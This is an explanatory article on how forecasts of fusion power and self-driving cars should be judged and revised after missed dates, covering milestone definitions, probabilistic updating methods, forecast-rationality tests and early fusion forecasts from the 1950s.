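# Updating arrival forecasts for fusion power and self-driving cars after repeated misses

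## Fusion, driverless cars and what counts as a missed date

Fusion power is electricity made from the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they join. Driving automation is the use of a computer to do some or all of the work of driving. Researchers, governments and companies have given dates for the arrival of both, in the case of fusion since the 1950s. Many of those dates passed without the technology, and new dates followed. An arrival forecast is a statement of when a technology will first reach a named milestone, given as a date, a range or a probability. The records for fusion and driving automation are long enough to study how people respond when such forecasts fail. This matters beyond energy and transport because forecasters now give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most or all intellectual work that people can do, though definitions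 differ.

Both technologies arrive in stages, and a forecast of "fusion" or "self-driving cars" can refer to any of them.

### The milestones of fusion

Most fusion projects plan to burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must reach roughly 100 million degrees before enough of them collide hard enough to fuse. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of nuclei and loose electrons, and no solid wall can hold it. Engineers have two main ways to confine it. Some machines, most often ring-shaped ones called tokamaks, hold the plasma away from the walls with magnetic fields. Laser fusion uses a brief pulse of light to crush a small fuel capsule, which burns before it flies apart.

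The earliest milestone is energy gain, or Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the plasma or, in laser fusion, to the target. A laser experiment reaches ignition when Q exceeds 1. The National Ignition Facility, a US government laser in California, did this in December 2022. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, counted it as the only machine worldwide to have passed that mark as of August. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts, expects SPARC to be next.

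"Net fusion energy" is an easy phrase to misread, because Q leaves out most of the electricity that the machine consumes. The next milestone, net electricity, counts it. Suppose the heating system turns a fraction *a* of the electricity it draws into energy in the plasma, and the generating equipment turns a fraction *b* of the fusion energy back into electricity. For each unit of energy delivered to the plasma, the plant draws 1/*a* units of electricity and makes *bQ*. It breaks even when

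Q = 1 / (*a* × *b*).

With *a* at 50% and *b* at 40%, the plant needs a Q of 5 to break even, and more if it also has to power pumps, magnets and refrigeration. A laser that turns 1% of its electricity into light would need a Q of 250. As of December 2026, no fusion device has produced net electricity, and the only machine with a Q above 1 has no generating equipment.

The milestones after net electricity are a demonstration plant and a commercial plant. A demonstration plant is a first plant that sends electricity to the grid, not necessarily at a profit. A commercial plant is built to sell electricity at a competitive price, and it could come long after the demonstration plant. A fusion plant has to breed its own tritium from lithium, because almost none occurs naturally, and its inner walls have to survive years of bombardment by neutrons. A first plant can do these things badly or expensively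 and still count as a demonstration.

The industry's vocabulary blurs the order of milestones. In *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, Trabish (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, put SPARC at "about 80% complete". But SPARC is meant to demonstrate gain and will send no power to the grid. The company plans to do that with a later plant in Virginia, called ARC. SPARC's success should therefore not count as fulfilling a forecast of a demonstration plant.

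### The milestones of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the work is split between the system and the person.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
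| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout, ready to take over at once |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | May look away, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions, and reaches a safe stop alone if something fails | Nothing |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Supervised driving is the top of level 2. The car may handle a whole trip while a person watches, and Tesla has sold such a system under the name Full Self-Driving. A driverless service is level 4, which means it offers the public rides with no human driver or safety monitor in the vehicle, though remote staff may help. Nobody offers level 5, in which the car can drive itself anywhere.

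The level numbers don't quite rank systems by difficulty. A level 4 shuttle on one quiet road may be easier to build than a level 2 car that copes with most of a continent. The level 2 car relies on a driver to catch its errors, while the level 4 shuttle has to handle its own. A car that needs a person to take over once in a thousand miles looks superb in a video but can't be used without a driver.

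A Level 4 system is always limited to an operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather conditions for which it is approved. In its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the California Public Utilities Commission accepted an updated passenger safety plan from Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo had to submit the plan because its domain was growing. The approval covered 18 counties, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Hubbard added that the filed area shows where Waymo reports on its service, and that rides may happen in fewer places.

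Waymo's present scale is the best measure of how far level 4 has come. In mid-November 2026 it had 13 operating areas across the United States, by the company's count in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in late March 2026, according to *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh). Growth since then is harder to measure because in November the company said only that it carried more than half a million trips a week (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). California's data are more detailed, and Hubbard found 1,528,823 rides there in September, a state record and 50% more than a year earlier.

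Waymo says its cars had covered over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, counting only five metropolitan areas. A safety recall at the end of November covered its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

These numbers are large, but the service has narrow limits. In October, Waymo's riders in Las Vegas could travel only within a 24-square-mile area. Remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about 4 times per 100 rides by Hubbard's estimate, and some critics dispute that a service with such help is self-driving. Only five of the 13 areas had freeway driving before 11 November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The company then paused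 freeway rides everywhere.

### Hits, misses and slips

A forecast is missed if its date passes before the milestone is reached. If the forecast gives a range of years, it is missed when the last year of the range ends. What counts as a miss therefore depends on the milestone.

A forecast of fusion by 2022 was right, with a few weeks to spare, if it meant energy gain. If it meant net electricity, it was wrong by a wide margin, since the laser drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released. A forecast of driverless cars by 2020 also depends on the definition. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of suburban Phoenix in October of that year, so the forecast was right if it meant a driverless service in a limited area. It was wrong if it meant cars that could drive anywhere or that people could buy.

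Even a forecast about one company in one city can be ambiguous in this way. In the summer of 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon drive without a specialist behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first with only employees as passengers. By 14 October, anyone could hail a ride in San Diego or Tampa. A week later, Waymo was still letting in riders gradually in Las Vegas before opening to everyone. Whether a forecast of "Waymo in Las Vegas by October" came true therefore depends on whether the service had to be open to the general public.

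Milestones can also be reversed. According to Popa, Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, suspended them in May 2026, resumed them in late July and suspended them again in November. An arrival forecast is about when something first happens, so a forecast of public freeway rides by the end of 2025 still counts as a hit. A forecast of dependable service would need a different milestone, such as a full year without a suspension.

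Two further measures describe how a forecast moves. The years remaining are the forecast arrival date minus the date of the forecast. The slip is the revised arrival date minus the one it replaces. Suppose a laboratory's director says in 2010 that a demonstration plant will run in 2030, and in 2020 changes the date to 2045. The years remaining have gone from 20 to 25, and the slip is 15 years. There has been no miss, because in 2020 the original date is still ten years away. In the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away, the years remaining never change, so the arrival date slips by one year every year.

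### Four things that people call forecasts

A date can be a sales promise, a line in a construction plan, a survey answer or a forecast with a probability attached. Newspapers print all of these as predictions, but they are very different commitments, and a miss means something different in each case.

A company that makes a promise commits itself to trying and stakes some of its reputation on the attempt. Waymo (2025) wrote in December 2025, when it was serving over a million rides a month, that it was "on a path to hit" a million every week by the end of 2026. Helion Energy says it plans to provide electricity from fusion to Microsoft by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Neither statement includes a probability. A company also has reasons to name an early date whatever its engineers expect, since early dates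 attract investors and staff and put pressure on suppliers. A missed promise is therefore poor evidence of what anyone inside the company believed, but better evidence of how far outsiders should discount the company's next one.

A schedule is a conditional claim that a machine will be ready by a given date if the money arrives and the work goes to plan. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for example, tied SPARC's completion to a billion-dollar funding round. If a funder pays late or pays only half, the date may pass with no machine. That is a miss, but it doesn't test the planners' claim, and critics who quote the date without the condition are judging a claim the planners never made. Planners can also use the condition as an excuse, because few large projects receive exactly the money they asked for. The fair test is to check what the funders paid and when. Unlike promises, schedules list intermediate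 steps, so an outsider can often see a delay coming years before the final date. A figure such as "80% complete" is less useful because it doesn't show how long the last fifth will take.

Survey answers are the least binding kind of forecast. The researcher chooses the milestone and the wording, the respondent may spend a minute on the question, and usually nobody checks the answer years later against what happened. The published result is typically a median, which may match no respondent's view, as when half a panel expects a commercial fusion plant in the 2030s and half expects one after 2070. Panels also change between surveys, so the median can move by ten years even if nobody has changed their mind. However, most respondents have nothing to sell, and surveys include people who would never volunteer a date in public.

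A forecast that states probabilities can be scored against what happens. FutureSearch, a forecasting service that uses AI, has published one for the number of weekly paid Waymo rides that Alphabet will report with its fourth-quarter results in early 2027. The median is 650,000, the 10th percentile is 510,000 and the 90th is 880,000, which puts the chance of Waymo's promised million below 10%. The forecast doesn't match the promise exactly, because Waymo could reach a million rides and Alphabet could decline to publish the figure. At the start of December 2026, Waymo still has a few weeks to keep its promise. If it fails, FutureSearch will gain a little credibility.

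A single miss counts only a little against a forecaster, because one outcome can rarely refute a probability. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 880,000 rides or more, a reported 900,000 would be a surprise, but one they should expect about one time in ten. Similarly, if a forecaster gives a technology an even chance of arriving by 2040 and it doesn't, that is a miss by the definition, but a well-calibrated forecaster will have such misses half the time. Judging a forecaster requires either many forecasts or a check that their probabilities are consistent. For example, someone who gives a 10% chance to 880,000 rides or more cannot also give 15% to a million or more.

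## How a forecast should change when the date passes

Probabilities that one person states in different years also have to be consistent with each other. If a forecaster gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving in the 2020s and the decade ends without it, the earlier forecast largely determines what the forecaster should say in 2030. A revision is coherent if it follows from the earlier forecast and the new evidence by the rules of probability. This is a modest standard, because a forecaster who starts from a foolish view can still meet it for fifty years.

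### Cutting off the years that have passed

Suppose that at the start of 2020 a forecaster gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving in the 2020s, 30% in the 2030s, 25% in the 2040s, and 25% later or never. At the start of 2030 it still hasn't arrived, and there has been no other news. Arrival in the 2020s is now ruled out, so the forecaster divides each remaining probability by 0.8 to make the total 100% again. The 2030s now get 37.5%, and the 2040s and "later or never" get 31.25% each. The 2030s are still 1.2 times as likely as the 2040s.

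To write this as a formula, let *S*(*t*) be the chance, at the time of the original forecast, that *t* years pass without the technology. Statisticians call *S* the survival function. After *t* empty years, the chance that another *u* years also pass without it is

*S*(*t* + *u*) / *S*(*t*).

In the example, the chance of arrival in the 2030s rose from 30% to 37.5% after the technology failed to arrive in the 2020s, but the median arrival date still slipped by four years. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the technology an even chance of having arrived. In 2020 it was the start of 2040, because the 20% chance for the 2020s and the 30% chance for the 2030s add up to 50%. In 2030 the forecaster gives only a 37.5% chance of arrival by 2040. The other 12.5 points have to come from the 2040s and, if arrival is equally likely in each of those years, the total reaches 50% in 2044.

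*S*(*t*) is the forecast probability that the technology has not arrived by time *t*. At time *t*, the new median is the date when *S* falls to half of *S*(*t*), which can't be earlier than the original median, when *S* falls to a half. Whatever the starting forecast, a forecaster who learns only that the technology hasn't arrived should therefore never move the median earlier and will usually have to move it later, even if the original date is still years away. A later median is the normal, coherent response to an uneventful year, but the size of the shift needs checking, and it depends on the shape of the original forecast.

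### Fixed dates, constant hazards and unknown hazards

Some forecasters assign all their probability to one date. Their expected wait falls by one year each year, and the forecast date stays the same until it passes. Then the formula breaks down, because *S*(*t*) is zero and no probability is left to rescale. Someone who was certain of 2030 has no coherent way to choose a new date in 2031. They have to admit that they were never certain and work out which doubts they should have stated. Anyone who gives only a year will face the same problem if that year passes.

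The opposite case is a technology with a constant hazard rate, which means that its chance of arriving in the next year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, never changes. If the hazard rate is *h*, the chance that the technology hasn't arrived after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), where e is about 2.718, and the average wait is 1/*h* years. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives the decay of a radioactive atom as an example and calls the process memoryless because the remaining wait doesn't depend on the time already spent waiting.

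A physicist who said in both 1960 and 2020 that fusion was thirty years away could have been coherent throughout. With a constant hazard of 1/30 a year, the average wait is still thirty years after six decades of failure. The physicist would have been somewhat unlucky, though, because the same hazard leaves only a 13.5% chance (e^−2) of sixty years passing without an arrival. If "thirty years" means the median wait and not the average, the chance is 25%, because each thirty-year period then has an even chance of passing without an arrival.

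Keeping the hazard constant through sixty years of failure also means learning nothing from them, which makes sense only for a forecaster who knew the hazard exactly. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to hazards of 1/30 and 1/100 a year. The chance of sixty years without an arrival is 13.5% if the hazard is 1/30 and 55% if it is 1/100. After those years, the forecaster should put about 80% on 1/100, and the average remaining wait has grown from 65 years to 86.

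A forecaster who can't narrow the hazard down to two values needs a curve over all of them. The gamma distribution is a convenient choice because the update is so simple. It gives each hazard *h* a weight proportional to *h*^(*a*−1) × e^(−*bh*), where *a* sets the shape, *b* is a number of years, and the average hazard is *a*/*b*. Each empty year multiplies the weight of *h* by e^(−*h*), so *t* empty years turn *b* into *b* + *t* and leave *a* alone. Averaging over the curve gives the chance of *t* empty years:

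*S*(*t*) = (*b* / (*b* + *t*))^*a*.

The median years remaining are then (*b* + *t*) × (2^(1/*a*) − 1). For *a* = 1, this is *b* + *t*, which grows by one year with every year that passes. The median arrival date therefore slips by two years each year, twice as fast as in the joke.

The table starts each belief at a median of thirty years and then lets the years go by.

| What the forecaster believes | Median years remaining at the start | After 30 empty years | After 60 empty years | Chance, at the start, of 60 empty years |
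|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 30 | 0 | No rule | 0% |
| Constant hazard | 30 | 30 | 30 | 25% |
| Unknown hazard, *a* = 2, *b* = 72 | 30 | 42 | 55 | 30% |
| Unknown hazard, *a* = 1, *b* = 30 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 33% |

The growth doesn't depend on the gamma curve. Ord treated every hazard rate between zero and some maximum as equally likely and found that the median time remaining approaches the time already elapsed. This is a form of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to last longer still. Ord was writing about how long things such as books and buildings survive, but the same reasoning can apply to how long a technology remains absent. Ord attributes the change to the observer rather than the thing observed, so the expected wait can grow without the technology getting any harder.

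The forecast number of years remaining can grow even while the true hazard rises. Suppose steady progress makes the hazard proportional to the time since research began, so that it is twice as high in year 40 as in year 20, but nobody knows how high it was to begin with. Ord's formulas then imply that the median years remaining eventually grow by about 0.4 a year. Engineers could correctly report progress every year and still have reason to move the date back. But the effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, and it fades with time if the forecaster is sure that the hazard is above some minimum.

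### Forecasting from the elapsed time alone

Laplace's rule gives a forecast from the length of the wait without a choice of shape, but the answer depends on how the wait is divided into trials. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the early nineteenth century that after *n* failures in a row the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show the problem this creates for events in time in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. For example, if two seismologists have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake, the one who counts the decade as a single trial gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while the one who counts ten one-year trials gets 52%.

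One recommended formula gives the same forecast whether time is divided into months or years. After *T* years without the event, the chance of none in the next *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*), which is the gamma formula with *a* = 1 and only the observed years counted. Seventy years of fusion research without net electricity would give a 12.5% chance of success in the next ten. But someone who thinks that only the last twenty years of work were serious should set *T* to 20, which raises the chance to 33%.

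A formula whose result depends so heavily on the start date is only a rough guide. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* requires the forecaster to choose and defend the start date, the definition of a trial, and the chance of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule sets that chance at 50%, and *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* attributes the rule's tendency to overstate the odds of unprecedented events to this assumption. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their own formula has a similar weakness when there was good reason to expect a long wait and the wait so far has been short.

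The right way to extrapolate from elapsed time depends on what kind of thing is being timed, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) argue. Ord illustrates this with human lives. If you guess, for every person at every age, that they will live as long again, exactly half of the guesses will be too low and half too high, yet the rule is absurd for a baby and for a ninety-year-old. Fusion and driverless cars come with plans, prototypes and budgets, and a forecaster who looks only at elapsed time ignores all of that evidence.

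### A worked example with three possibilities

Most people who follow a project think it might go to plan, might turn out to be much harder than the planners thought, or might never work. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to "on plan", with arrival equally likely at any time in the next ten years, 30% to "slow", with a constant hazard of 1/40 a year, and 10% to "never". The chance of arrival within ten years is then 67%, of which 60 percentage points come from "on plan".

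Now suppose ten years pass without an arrival. Updating the forecast means multiplying each weight by the chance of ten empty years under that story. Under "on plan" that chance was zero, so its weight becomes zero. Under "slow" it was e^(−10/40), or 78%, so its 30% weight shrinks to 23.4%. "Never" keeps its 10%. The remaining weights total 33.4%, and dividing each by that total gives 70% for "slow" and 30% for "never". The chance of arrival in the next ten years is now 70% of 22%, or 15.5%, down from 67% a decade earlier.

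| Empty years so far | On plan | Slow | Never | Chance of arrival in the next year | Chance of arrival by year 20 | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 6.7% | 72% | Year 7.5 |
| 5 | 45% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 58% | Year 10 |
| 9 | 15% | 60% | 25% | 16.5% | 29% | Year 44 |
| 10 | 0% | 70% | 30% | 1.7% | 15.5% | Year 60 |

The chance of arrival in the next year more than doubles as the deadline approaches, then falls sharply once it passes. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes the same pattern at a bus stop late at night. There is a 60% chance that the bus still runs, and if it does, it is equally likely to come in any of the next six five-minute slots. After 25 minutes without a bus, the chance that it comes at all has fallen from 60% to 20%, while the chance that it comes in the next five minutes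 has risen from 10% to 20%. Someone waiting there can be right to feel more hopeful about the next five minutes and less hopeful that the bus will come at all. Similarly, an engineer who says in year 9 that success has never been closer may be right, even though the chance of ever succeeding has fallen.

The median changes more than any of the probabilities. It moves from year 7.5 to year 60, mostly in the second half of the decade. Each step follows from the original forecast, though to an outsider who sees only the dates, the change looks like panic or proof that nobody believed the first date.

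A project's defenders could fairly object that projects often run a few years late, so "on plan" shouldn't end abruptly at year 10. Suppose it covers fifteen years instead. After ten years without arrival, "on plan" still has a weight of 37%, and the chance of arrival in the next ten years is 47%, three times as high as in the ten-year version. The size of the update therefore depends heavily on how much lateness the forecaster allowed for, which few people state. But the longer allowance also lowers the initial chance of arrival within ten years from 67% to 47%. A forecaster can't start with the 67% and then switch to the fifteen-year allowance once the deadline has passed.

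The example also assumes that every year counts equally. If a funder pays nothing for five of the ten years and work stops, only five years of the project have passed, and the forecaster should use the row for year 5, unless the lack of money reflects doubts about the project. Good enough news can also bring the forecast date forward, even as years pass without an arrival. Suppose that in year 9 the builders finish the machine on time, and that this was ten times as likely if the project was on plan as if it wasn't. The weight on "on plan" then rises from 15% to 64%.

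Few people calculate how much a missed date should change their forecast. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people revise their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence.

### Many small delays and one sudden arrival

The same numbers illustrate the martingale property, the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. At the start, the forecaster gives a 72% chance to arrival by year 20. Ten years on, there are two possibilities. Either the technology has come, which has a chance of 66.6%, and the probability is 100%, or it hasn't, and the probability is 15.5%. Weighting the two gives

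66.6% × 100% + 33.4% × 15.5% = 71.8%,

which is the 72% that the forecaster began with. If the average had come out lower, the forecaster would have been expecting to become more pessimistic, and should have been more pessimistic already.

A run of delays doesn't by itself make a forecaster incoherent. In this example, there is a 93% chance that the technology doesn't arrive in the first year, in which case the probability of arrival by year 20 falls by two points, to 70%. There is a 7% chance that it does arrive, which raises the probability by 28 points. Weighted by their chances, the two changes cancel out. A coherent forecaster should therefore expect to make small downward revisions in most years, and here the chance of making ten in a row is one in three.

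The joke that fusion is always thirty years away works the same way. With a constant hazard of 1/30 per year, each year without an arrival pushes the average arrival date back by one year. Each year also brings a 3.3% chance that the technology arrives, about 29.5 years ahead of the forecast date. The 96.7% chance of a one-year slip and the 3.3% chance of a 29.5-year gain average to zero, but anyone looking back at a technology that still hasn't arrived sees only the slips.

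A forecaster who thinks new evidence might push the average arrival date back should also think it might bring the date forward. If a laboratory's director gives 2045 as the average date but knows they will change it to 2050 at next year's review whatever happens, the director should say 2050 today. This rule applies to average dates and probabilities but not to medians, and a forecaster who thinks the technology might never arrive has no average date. The clearest record for an outsider to check is a series of probabilities that the technology will arrive by the same named year.

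### Years remaining against the calendar

Few forecasters have left such a record, and many have left only dates. The simplest way to analyze dates is to plot the years remaining against the year of the forecast. The slope is the average slip per year minus one. A fixed date gives a slope of −1. A window with equally likely years and a firm end gives −0.5, because the median is always halfway through the remaining years. A constant hazard gives zero, and an unknown hazard gives about +0.4 with *a* = 2 and +1 with *a* = 1.

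This is a weak test of coherence, because every one of these slopes is coherent for some forecaster. The only slope that looks suspicious by itself is one steeper than −1, which means that the forecaster keeps moving the date earlier. Years without an arrival can't justify that, so the forecaster would need to have had good news.

The laboratory director in the earlier example predicted in 2010 that a demonstration plant would arrive in 2030, and by 2020 had moved the date to 2045. The years remaining rose from 20 to 25 over a decade, a slope of +0.5. A gamma curve with *a* = 1.7 and *b* = 40 gives these medians, and it gave a 68% chance that the first ten years would pass without a plant, so the revision may have been reasonable. But some curve will fit nearly any two dates, so the slope tests a forecast only when the forecaster has also said how sure they were. If the director had put the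 chance of a working plant by 2030 at 99%, moving the date to 2045 only because ten years had passed without one would be hard to defend.

Outsiders also tend to draw a trend line through forecasts by different people. The predicted date can then move even though nobody has revised a forecast, as a survey's results can shift when its panel members change.

### Predicting one revision from the last

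Economists have a stricter test, developed for fixed-event forecasts, which are repeated forecasts of the same thing, such as forecasts of inflation in a particular December made every month until the figure is published. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed that if forecasters use everything they know, nobody should be able to predict their next revision from their earlier ones.

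*Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) works backwards to show that each forecast revision should have an expected value of zero. Just before the announcement, only one revision remains, the jump from the last forecast to the true figure, which is also the forecast error. A forecaster who could have predicted that error from their own past revisions should already have corrected it, so its expected value is zero. One step earlier, the error is the sum of the last two revisions. That sum also has an expected value of zero, and so does the final revision, so the one before it must too. The same argument applies to every earlier revision.

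To run the test, an analyst fits the equation

revision = *α* + *β* × previous revision + noise

and checks whether *α* and *β* are both zero. A positive *β* means that the forecaster takes in news by instalments, so that one cut tends to follow another. The path of a good forecast should look "spiky", as Bakhshi and colleagues put it, and a smooth glide towards the truth is a bad sign. Nordhaus found positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices.

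Later results are less uniform. Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011), in *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*, collected estimates of *β* from about −0.5 to 0.5, and they doubt that the sign reveals much about the cause. A forecaster whose answers are pure noise around an unchanging view would produce a *β* of −0.5, so a negative *β* does not necessarily mean that the forecaster overreacted and then retreated.

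To apply the test to arrival forecasts, an analyst needs forecasts of one fixed thing, such as the chance of arrival by 2050, because "years remaining" refers to a new date each time. A worse problem arises if the technology still hasn't arrived. In the worked example, the probability of arrival by year 20 falls by 2.0 points in the first year without arrival, by 2.3 in the second, and by 14 in the tenth. Every revision is downward and larger than the one before it. An analyst who ran the test on this history alone would find the revisions predictable and wrongly conclude that a coherent forecaster was incoherent. The test works only if the data also include cases in which a technology arrived and the probability jumped to 100%. In economics, *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) also combines events, but does so to make the test more powerful when each event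 has only a few forecasts.

A newer check doesn't work for arrival forecasts either. The range of plausible values for next December's inflation should narrow as December approaches, and Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, found that professional forecasters' stated uncertainty fits this pattern. An arrival has no fixed date, so its range need not narrow. With an unknown hazard, *a* = 1 and *b* = 30, the middle half of the forecast runs from 10 to 90 years ahead at the start and from 30 to 270 years ahead after sixty years without an arrival. A forecaster whose range widens after a long series of misses may therefore be updating correctly.

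### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should be learning something. For a probability *p*, they measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. The martingale property implies that a coherent forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

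In the worked example, the expected squared change in the probability equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The uncertainty about arrival by year 20 starts at 0.718 × 0.282, or 0.202. By year 10 it is zero if the technology has arrived and 0.131 if it hasn't, which averages to 0.044 when weighted by the chance of each. The expected fall is 0.159. The probability rises by 0.282 if the technology has arrived and falls by 0.563 if it hasn't. Squaring these changes and weighting them by their chances also gives 0.159.

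Forecasters who change their estimates with every headline but end up no more certain show too much movement. On a single question, though, the movement has to be extreme to show that the forecasts are incoherent. In a 2019 draft of the same article, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that if a forecaster starts at 50%, total movement must exceed 2.69 before an analyst can reject coherence at the usual 5% level. That takes about thirty swings of 30 points each. They call this limit conservative and think the true one is nearer 1.3, which would still take about fifteen such swings.

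Too little movement in a forecast on a single question does not show that the forecaster is incoherent. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a candidate who will win an election unless they commit a gaffe, which has a tiny chance of happening each day. If no gaffe comes, a coherent observer's confidence rises in steps so small that the total movement is close to zero. The probability that a technology will arrive by a deadline falls in the same way as time passes without its arrival.

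The test is more useful with several questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 as a rule of thumb. A coherent forecaster who starts at 50% on each question would need about a dozen settled questions to reach that. In their data from earlier studies, which covered nearly 300 geopolitical events, forecasters' estimates moved 20% more than they should have.

They also prove that if people report only an expected value and no probabilities, any series of values, however wild, is likely under some coherent set of beliefs. If a laboratory forecasts 2030, then 2060, then 2035, then 2080 without saying how uncertain it is, nobody can show from the dates alone that its beliefs were incoherent.

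### Multiplying the misses

A much simpler check needs only the stated probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology an 80% chance of arriving within five years, repeats that forecast each time the five years run out, and misses five times in a row. The forecaster gave each miss a 20% chance, so the chance of all five is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%.

Multiplying these probabilities is valid even though the misses surely aren't independent, because the forecaster stated each 80% knowing about the earlier misses. In the worked example, the chance of no arrival in the first ten years is 33.4%, and the chance of then having none in the next ten is 84.5%. Their product is 28.2%, which matches the original forecast's chance of no arrival in twenty years. But this works only if the periods don't overlap. If the forecaster gives a new date before the old one has passed, multiplying counts some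 years twice.

A forecaster who fails this check may still be coherent, since saying 80% every five years amounts to believing in a constant hazard of about 0.3 a year. But that belief has done very badly. It gave five misses in a row a probability of about 0.03%, while a rival who forecast a 20% chance each time would have given them 33%, about a thousand times higher. An observer who initially favoured the first forecaster at odds of 99 to 1 should now favour the rival at about 10 to 1.

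Sales promises and construction schedules usually come without a probability, so there are no probabilities to multiply across a series of misses. Critics sometimes assume that a confident announcement means at least an 80% chance of meeting the date. That assumption can be a fair way to decide how far to trust the next announcement, but it is weak evidence of what the speaker believed. Critics also choose which forecasters to criticize after seeing the results. If thousands of people make such forecasts, one or two may miss five times in a row by bad luck alone, and those are the people who get remembered.

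### How little one history can settle

Fusion will produce net electricity for the first time only once, so the errors in all forecasts of that date depend on a single event. Bakhshi and colleagues found that fund managers' inflation forecasts were above the true figure in six of the seven years studied. Within any one year, nearly all the monthly forecasts were wrong in the same direction, but a single late shock could have caused that, so a year of one-sided errors doesn't prove the forecasters were irrational. A century of missed fusion dates could likewise have a single cause, such as one plasma instability that nobody foresaw.

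A long wait is also weaker evidence about why a technology hasn't arrived than people tend to think. Sixty years without arrival have a probability of 13.5% if the hazard is a constant 1/30 per year and 100% if the technology is impossible, which favours "impossible" by a factor of about seven. Someone who initially gave a 5% chance that fusion power would never work, and otherwise accepted the 1/30 hazard, should have raised that chance to 28% after the sixty years. The same wait is enough to discredit a forecaster who gave high odds to arrival in each successive decade.

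Fusion is a famous case because it is late. Technologies that arrived soon after the first forecasts left no series of revised dates to study. To test whether forecasters in general are too optimistic, researchers need to choose technologies before knowing how they turned out, and count the early arrivals along with the misses.

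## Published forecasts of fusion power since the 1950s

The best-known early forecast of fusion power came from the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955. In his opening speech, he predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" (quoted in International Atomic Energy Agency, 2008).

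Finding a method is a much easier milestone than selling electricity, but the press treated the two as the same. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that Bhabha expected useful electric power by 1975, and that he called even this conservative. That forecast missed. Bhabha's own words, which forecast a method, are harder to judge, because a generous reader could count what the American firm KMS Fusion had done by 1974. It had produced fusion with lasers, though it got far less energy out than it put in, according to Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*.

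Other physicists at the conference refused to name a date. John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic laboratory at Harwell, thought nobody could forecast when fusion would be harnessed, according to *Harnessing H-Power* (1955) in the New Zealand newspaper Press.

Few of these early forecasters gave a second date to compare with their first, but Bhabha may have. According to Modern Power Systems, a reporter at the next Geneva conference asked him how much longer fusion would take, and he answered "Twenty minus two". If the story is true, he was keeping to his original date, though he subtracted two years when three had passed.

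### ZETA and the forecasts of 1958

Cockcroft gave a date after all in January 1958, when Harwell announced the results of ZETA, a ring-shaped machine that squeezed deuterium plasma with a strong electric current. The plasma reached about five million degrees, lasted a few thousandths of a second and gave off neutrons. Cockcroft told reporters he was 90% certain that at least some of the neutrons came from thermonuclear reactions, meaning fusion driven by the heat of the plasma. He said in Time's *Toward H-Power* that practical fusion power would take at least ten years and might take fifty, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess.

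Most newspapers shortened this to twenty years, Pease (2008) recalls in *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'*. UK Parliament's *Controlled thermonuclear reactions* records a minister telling the House of Commons that the remaining research was "of uncertain duration". Later in the exchange, the minister said Cockcroft had perhaps erred "on the side of modesty" in the number of years he named.

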